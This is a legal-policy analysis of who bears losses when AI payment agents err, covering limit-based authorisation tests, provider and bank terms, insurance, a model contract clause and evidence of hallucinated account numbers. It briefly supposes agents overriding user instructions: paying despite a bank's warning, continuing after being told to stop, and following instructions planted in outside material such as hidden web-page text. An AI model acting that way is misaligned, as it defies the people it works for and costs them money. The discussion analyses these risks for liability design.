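Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* suggests an approach that British regulators may propose. A user who gives her agent £100 a month hasn't specifically authorised any single payment, so it is hard to say which payments are unauthorised. The law firm would split the question in two:

1. Did the user authorise the agent to act for her at all, and within what limits?
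2. Was this particular payment within those limits?

If a thief set up the agent in her name, the payment fails at the first stage. If she set up the agent herself and it spends £130 in a month, the amount over the limit fails at the second stage, and the company that deployed the agent might be partly responsible. Checking in stages is simpler than asking what she intended for every purchase, and it separates the thief's act from the agent's error.

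The second stage works only if the limits are clear enough to apply, and the small firm's permission for "routine invoices" is too vague. If its agent pays £840 for an emergency boiler repair, the test requires a court to compare the payment with the limit, but has no rule for deciding whether the repair was routine.

The test has a different weakness with the flight, which passes both stages because it was within every limit the traveller set, but is still useless to her. Regulators could count only limits that software can check, which would make the test predictable but would bring back the literal standard. They could instead ask at the second stage whether a reasonable agent would have gone ahead without asking first. That would help the traveller, but payment firms would find it much harder to apply to millions of payments.

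When a limit is unclear, a sensible rule would be to interpret it against whoever wrote it. British law already gives consumers the more favourable reading of an ambiguous term in a trader's contract. If the provider offered a tick-box labelled "routine invoices", it should bear any loss that results from leaving "routine" undefined. The case against the provider is weaker if the owner typed the phrase herself, but the provider still chose to accept instructions in ordinary language, and its agent could have asked her what she meant.

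Pinsent Masons also expects that merchants will have to check an agent's authority before completing a sale. A shop could verify that a mandate exists and covers the price, but the heating engineer cannot know what the owner considers routine. The firm suggests a cooling-off period for purchases by agents, which would let the buyer cancel without proving what she had meant. This would help the traveller only if it covered airline tickets, which Britain's existing 14-day right to cancel online purchases does not.

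## Allocating losses from hallucinated outputs by rule and contract

An invented account number is in one respect a simpler problem than a vague instruction, because nobody could have wanted the payment. The parties only have to agree in advance who bears the loss, and most agent providers' and banks' standard terms already make the user bear it.

### What agent providers promise now

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) explains that the user reviews the items and the total, then approves each purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The agent pays with a substitute card number, and the card's protections still apply to eligible disputes. These protections may not help a user whose agent invented a feature of the product, because she approved the purchase herself.

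OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for transactions that its agents carry out for them. Users must give the agent suitable guidance, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider. Separate terms also apply to the wallet. OpenAI forbids developers of third-party ChatGPT apps to initiate or facilitate money transfers.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also make the user responsible for every action the software takes for her, and state that actions may contain errors. Under the terms, she should not rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. Checking a payment is useful only before the money leaves her account, so the contract comes close to requiring human confirmation.

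Anthropic then excludes liability for all damages as far as the law allows. It caps any remaining liability at the greater of $100 or the fees she paid in the previous six months. If she paid $20 a month, she could recover at most $120. She also agrees to cover Anthropic's losses if her use of the service leads to a claim against the company.

The small firm would usually get a commercial contract instead. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large provider's updated commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

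### Banks refuse the loss too

Under OpenAI's terms, a user should take a wrong payment up with her bank, but in the autumn of 2026 American banks were preparing to refuse such claims. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab don't allow outside agents to log in as the customer. From January 2027, if a Chase customer gives an agent access anyway, Chase will treat everything the agent does as authorised by the customer.

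Wells Fargo lets customers use agents at their own risk. Since 24 November, its contract has treated all agents' transactions as authorised. The bank's summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says only that the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as the customer's own. The May version of the contract, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), already treated a human delegate's transactions as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend".

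According to the Swedish business site Realtid's *Bankerna*, the new terms also require a Wells Fargo customer who withdraws an agent's authority to keep evidence that she did so and show it on request. She remains liable until she has notified the bank. A consultant quoted there asks what happens if the customer can prove that she told the agent to stop but it continued anyway.

Citigroup holds customers responsible for what outside AI agents do, but TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi's own AI tools bring them no extra liability. A customer might therefore bear the loss from a number invented by ChatGPT but not from one invented by Citi's assistant. Shops are taking similar positions. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that Target classifies agents' purchases as authorised by the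 customer.

### Whether courts would uphold these terms

In Britain, AI providers probably can't disclaim all liability to consumers. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a trader to perform a service with reasonable care and skill, and the trader can't exclude that duty by contract or cap damages below the price the consumer paid. A higher cap binds the consumer only if it is fair. The big providers know about these limits, and Anthropic has a separate British version of its *Consumer Terms of Service*. European Union law also lets courts strike out unfair terms in consumer contracts.

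A British consumer would still have to show that the provider was careless. One invented number doesn't prove carelessness, because every current model sometimes produces false values. She would have a stronger case if she argued that the provider sent money to an account number without checking it against anything. GoCardless' *AI Adoption Plan* (2026) points out that general-purpose AI tools fall outside British financial regulation and that the usual complaint routes don't apply, so she would probably have to make that argument in court. As a regulated payments company, GoCardless benefits from drawing this contrast, but its description is correct.

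The small firm has weaker protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a supplier's standard terms can limit its liability for carelessness only if the limit is reasonable, and courts consider whether the supplier could have insured itself. The Act may not apply if the contract is genuinely under Californian law.

American courts enforce caps and disclaimers more readily, even against consumers, although they may refuse if a term is grossly one-sided. Arbitration clauses also keep many of these disputes out of court. The banks' terms are easier to challenge, because customers can't sign away their rights under Regulation E, the federal rule on consumer transfers. Citi's new agreement reportedly leaves the customer with the loss even if her AI tool leaks her login. But if a thief uses that login, calling the transfer authorised in the contract shouldn't make it authorised under Regulation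 E. When an AI tool invents an account number, the banks' terms mostly restate what Regulation E already implies.

Hill (2026), in *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*, reports that a senior New York enforcement attorney warned in November that terms of service may not fully protect agents' makers, and suggested that consumers could bring product liability claims. PYMNTS reports that a New York enforcement attorney, apparently the same one, argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. However, American courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial loss.

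### Card network rules and American Express

Visa requires agent providers to register and keep records, but these requirements don't entitle a cardholder to a refund. Goodwin's guidance on Mondaq also mentions new rules or guidance from Mastercard, whose Agent Pay programme registers agents before they can pay. These rules bind companies in the network, and a cardholder benefits only through the disputes her own bank will take up.

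Card networks could do more, because they already assign some losses to whichever side lacked a safeguard. In October 2015, the American networks moved the cost of counterfeit card fraud to whichever side hadn't adopted chip technology. If a thief used a copied chip card at a shop that could read only magnetic stripes, the shop's side paid. Shops bought new terminals, and Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with them had fallen by more than three-quarters. The rule was easy to apply because anyone could see whether a shop had a chip terminal, but it is much harder for outsiders to see whether an agent provider checked an account number.

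In November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* described American Express as the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. The value of this protection depends on its conditions, particularly which agents qualify and who decides that a purchase was incorrect. Even generous terms would do little for the small firm's invoices, which it pays by bank transfer. Bank of America is working on protocols for who is liable when an AI authorises a payment, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The bank's chief executive wants a person to authorise money leaving an account.

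### Laws and proposals that could move the loss

*India Eyes AI-Driven UPI Payments as NPCI Weighs Agent Protocol* (Vaughn, 2026) describes an Indian proposal, "liability follows control", that would divide losses by cause. Banks would be liable for authentication failures, payment companies for execution errors, merchants for misrepresentation, and AI providers for transactions outside the user's authenticated instructions. Consumers would get redress without first having to identify whose software failed. The article looks machine-written and doesn't name who made the proposal, so the details are uncertain.

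As described, the proposal would make the AI provider cover the loss when an agent invents an account number, since the owner told the agent to pay her supplier. The proposal is less helpful when two controls fail, such as when the agent invents the number and the bank doesn't check the name. It also doesn't account for a user who gave her agent far too much freedom.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a merchant sued the small firm over an order, for example, the firm couldn't use that defense. The claimant still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the loss or that somebody else was at fault.

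Air Canada tried something like that defence in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. The airline's website chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but the actual policy, on another page of the site, didn't allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this idea. It found that the airline had carelessly misinformed Moffatt and that he had no duty to check one part of the website against another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

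That reasoning is hard to reconcile with terms that tell users to verify everything. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot was speaking to a customer on Air Canada's behalf, whereas an invoice agent acts for the person who loses the money. The case would help the owner most if the agent had falsely told her that it had checked the account number against the supplier's records. Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result as the tribunal.

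The firm also describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy that would make companies liable when their agents hack into systems. The bill wouldn't affect the £900 case below, because inventing an account number isn't hacking.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, but its rules on evidence are worth copying. A claimant who presents a plausible case can get a court to order the producer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the producer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

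### Insurance for model errors

The owner's existing insurance is unlikely to cover the loss. A crime policy usually covers theft and fraud, and an invented number involves neither. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they would rarely pay for a misdirected transfer even without an AI exclusion. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in these policies.

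Professional liability insurance matters more, because it could pay when a customer sues the agent provider. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for this and some other kinds of policy. A provider whose policy included it would have to pay such claims itself.

Some insurers cover losses from AI errors. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla launched a policy at Lloyd's of London for firms whose customers sue over an AI tool's errors. Armilla's policy was designed to pay when a tool performs worse than the insurer initially expected. If the insurer expected one wrong payment in 10,000 and the agent errs at that rate, the insured firm may not be able to claim for any of the wrong payments.

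Insurers also worry about many claims at once. If a model update causes one £900 error at each of 10,000 firms, the losses total £9 million in a day. Participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable suggested that larger transactions should require insurance or a deposit that the provider could forfeit. Either would help a customer whose provider had run out of money.

### A clause for agent errors

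The roundtable's participants expected businesses to allocate much of the loss between themselves by contract, so the small firm's agreement with its provider is a natural place to start. A useful clause has to define errors by what the parties can check in records, because the model's internal workings won't settle a dispute over an invoice.

| Error | Test | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The account number, payee or amount appears in nothing the agent read and doesn't follow from it by correct arithmetic | Provider, above the excess |
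| Manipulation | The detail comes from an outsider's material and conflicts with the owner's records, or the material contains instructions to the agent | Provider, above the excess, unless the owner told the agent to accept new details unchecked |
| Ambiguous instruction | Every detail is accurate, but the owner didn't want the payment | Provider if a reasonable agent would have asked first; otherwise the owner |

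Agent providers may object to covering losses from manipulation, because a fraudster caused them. But providers can compare new bank details with old ones, and after paying they can still recover the money from the fraudster or claim any bank refund the owner was due. Treating the first two rows alike also avoids many arguments about which row a loss belongs in.

The other terms could be as follows, with figures chosen only for illustration:

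- *Burden of proof.* The owner shows that the money went to someone she didn't owe. The provider must then show where the account number came from. If it can't, the clause treats the number as hallucinated.
- *Logs.* For 13 months, the provider keeps the owner's instructions, copies of everything the agent read, the final payment details, any bank warnings and the model version. It gives her the relevant records within ten working days of a complaint.
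- *Notice.* She reports an error within 30 days of the statement that shows it. If she is late, she loses only what an earlier report would have saved.
- *Excess.* She bears the first £50 of each loss.
- *Cap.* The provider pays at most £10,000 a year to each customer.
- *Refund first.* The provider pays within ten working days of finding or presuming an error, and takes over her claims against anyone else.

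The 13 months match the longest period British law allows for reporting an unauthorised payment. A ticked box doesn't adequately record her instructions, and Goodwin advises providers to keep evidence of what the user reviewed, when, and on what conditions.

The clause also has to define the loss. Roundtable participants gave the example of a buyer with a £200 limit whose agent finds the product for £202. If the agent buys it and she keeps it, a £2 refund seems right, because a full refund would give her the product free. The firm that paid an invented account received nothing, so its loss is the whole payment less anything the bank recovers.

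A cap per customer protects the provider from one large claim but not from thousands of small ones. A cap on the provider's total payments would protect it from both but leave some customers unpaid, so insurance is the better answer if the provider can get it.

#### Recourse against the model's developer

A provider that builds its agent on another company's model will want to pass some of the loss on to that company, but standard terms like those Dickinson Wright describes make this difficult, and so do usage policies. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that Anthropic's updated policy requires a person with the authority to review and change the model's recommendations in high-risk financial uses. If automatic payments counted as such a use, a provider that broke the policy would have a weak claim against Anthropic, although it's doubtful that routine invoices would count. The law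 firm Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) adds that a company building on the model may also have to answer for its users' conduct.

The developer can also fairly argue that it sold a general model it openly described as fallible, and that the provider chose to connect it to a bank account. Recourse against the developer makes more sense when it breaks a specific promise, such as to give notice before replacing a model version. If the developer changes the model without notice and it starts inventing numbers much more often, the provider couldn't have tested for the problem.

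### Three allocations of a £900 loss

Suppose the agent has to pay a £900 invoice and invents an account number that happens to belong to a stranger. The bank warns that the name doesn't match, but the agent pays anyway. The stranger spends the money before anyone notices, so nobody can recover it.

One contract leaves the whole loss with the owner, another makes the provider pay everything above £50, and a third divides the loss equally among the parties whose controls failed. The table also varies some of the facts.

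| What happened | User bears all | Provider pays above £50 | Loss follows the failed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invented the number and ignored the bank's warning | Owner £900 | Owner £50, provider £850 | Provider £900 |
| The agent invented the number and the bank failed to check the name | Owner £900 | Owner £50, provider £850 | Provider £450, bank £450 |
| The agent invented the number and the owner had switched off her list of approved accounts | Owner £900 | Owner £50, provider £850 | Provider £450, owner £450 |
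| Nobody can tell where the number came from | Owner £900 | Owner £50, provider £850, if the contract presumes an agent error | No answer without a similar presumption |

If the user bears the whole loss, the payment may go unchecked. Suppose one such payment in 10,000 goes to an invented account, making the average loss 9p per payment. The owner's ten-second check still costs 5.6p and would save only 4.5p if it caught half the errors, so she reasonably skips it. The provider could compare the payment with past invoices for 1p, which would catch nine errors in ten and save 8.1p. But the owner would receive all of that saving, and she can't tell which providers make the comparison.

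With the £50 excess, the provider's own average loss is 8.5p per invoice. The comparison costs 1p and saves the provider about 7.7p, so it would install the check. For a firm with 500 such invoices a year, the check and the remaining refunds would cost the provider about £9.25, which it could add to its price. The provider would also have a reason to refuse risky requests, such as paying an account it had never seen.

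The weakness is that the owner, with only £50 at stake, has little reason to keep her supplier list up to date or read her payment notices. A dishonest owner could arrange a payment to a friend and blame the agent. Good logs would usually expose that, because the friend's account number would have to appear in something the agent read.

When the party whose control failed bears the loss, each party has a reason to maintain its own safeguards, and the result in each row looks fair. But somebody has to investigate which control failed, and three parties arguing over £900 could easily spend more than that. The owner's contract with her provider also can't bind her bank. Only legislation or payment system rules could make the bank pay its £450, so a scheme like India's would have to come from whoever runs or regulates the payment system.

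The last two approaches work better together. The provider quickly refunds the owner's losses above £50, without investigating who was careless. The companies then divide the cost among themselves according to which controls failed, and they handle enough cases to settle them in bulk. The owner should lose the refund only for something easy to prove, such as switching off the approved list after a clear warning.

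### Proving that a number was hallucinated

Every version of the clause depends on finding out where the account number came from, which is the hardest part. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that many disputes over agents' purchases will depend on who can prove their version of events. Proving a hallucination requires showing that the number appeared in none of the emails, attachments and web pages the agent read. If the provider kept only a web page's address, a fraudster could delete the page's hidden text after the payment, and an injected number would then look like an invented one.

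Asking the agent to explain the error doesn't help much, because a model can invent an explanation as easily as an account number. Running it again on the same invoice isn't conclusive either. If it invents a number once in 10,000 attempts, 100 repeat runs would all come out right about 99% of the time. The developer may also have replaced the model since the error.

Whether a payment goes through helps show whether an agent invented the bank account number or a fraudster planted it. Most invented numbers probably belong to nobody, so those payments fail, while a fraudster's number always works. Suppose agents invent ten numbers for every one that a fraudster plants, and one invented number in 100 belongs to a real account. For every 1,000 invented numbers there would be 100 planted ones, and money would reach 10 strangers and 100 fraudsters. About nine in ten completed payments to unknown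 accounts would then be fraud, even though hallucinations were ten times as common. These figures are hypothetical, but a completed payment does make fraud more likely, so a provider could reasonably suspect manipulation whenever the money arrived.

A completed blockchain payment doesn't show that the receiving address belongs to anyone, because the network also accepts payments to invented addresses. If the coins sit untouched for a year at a previously unused address, the agent probably invented the address, because a fraudster would have moved the coins.

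Better records would settle most cases. Software outside the model could record the document and line that supplied each account number, and send the owner a digital fingerprint of that record at the time of payment so that the provider couldn't alter it later undetected. The same software could also refuse to sign when it finds no source, which would stop most invented numbers before any money moved. The remaining cases would be harder, such as a smudged invoice on which the agent read a 3 and the owner insists the digit is clearly an 8.
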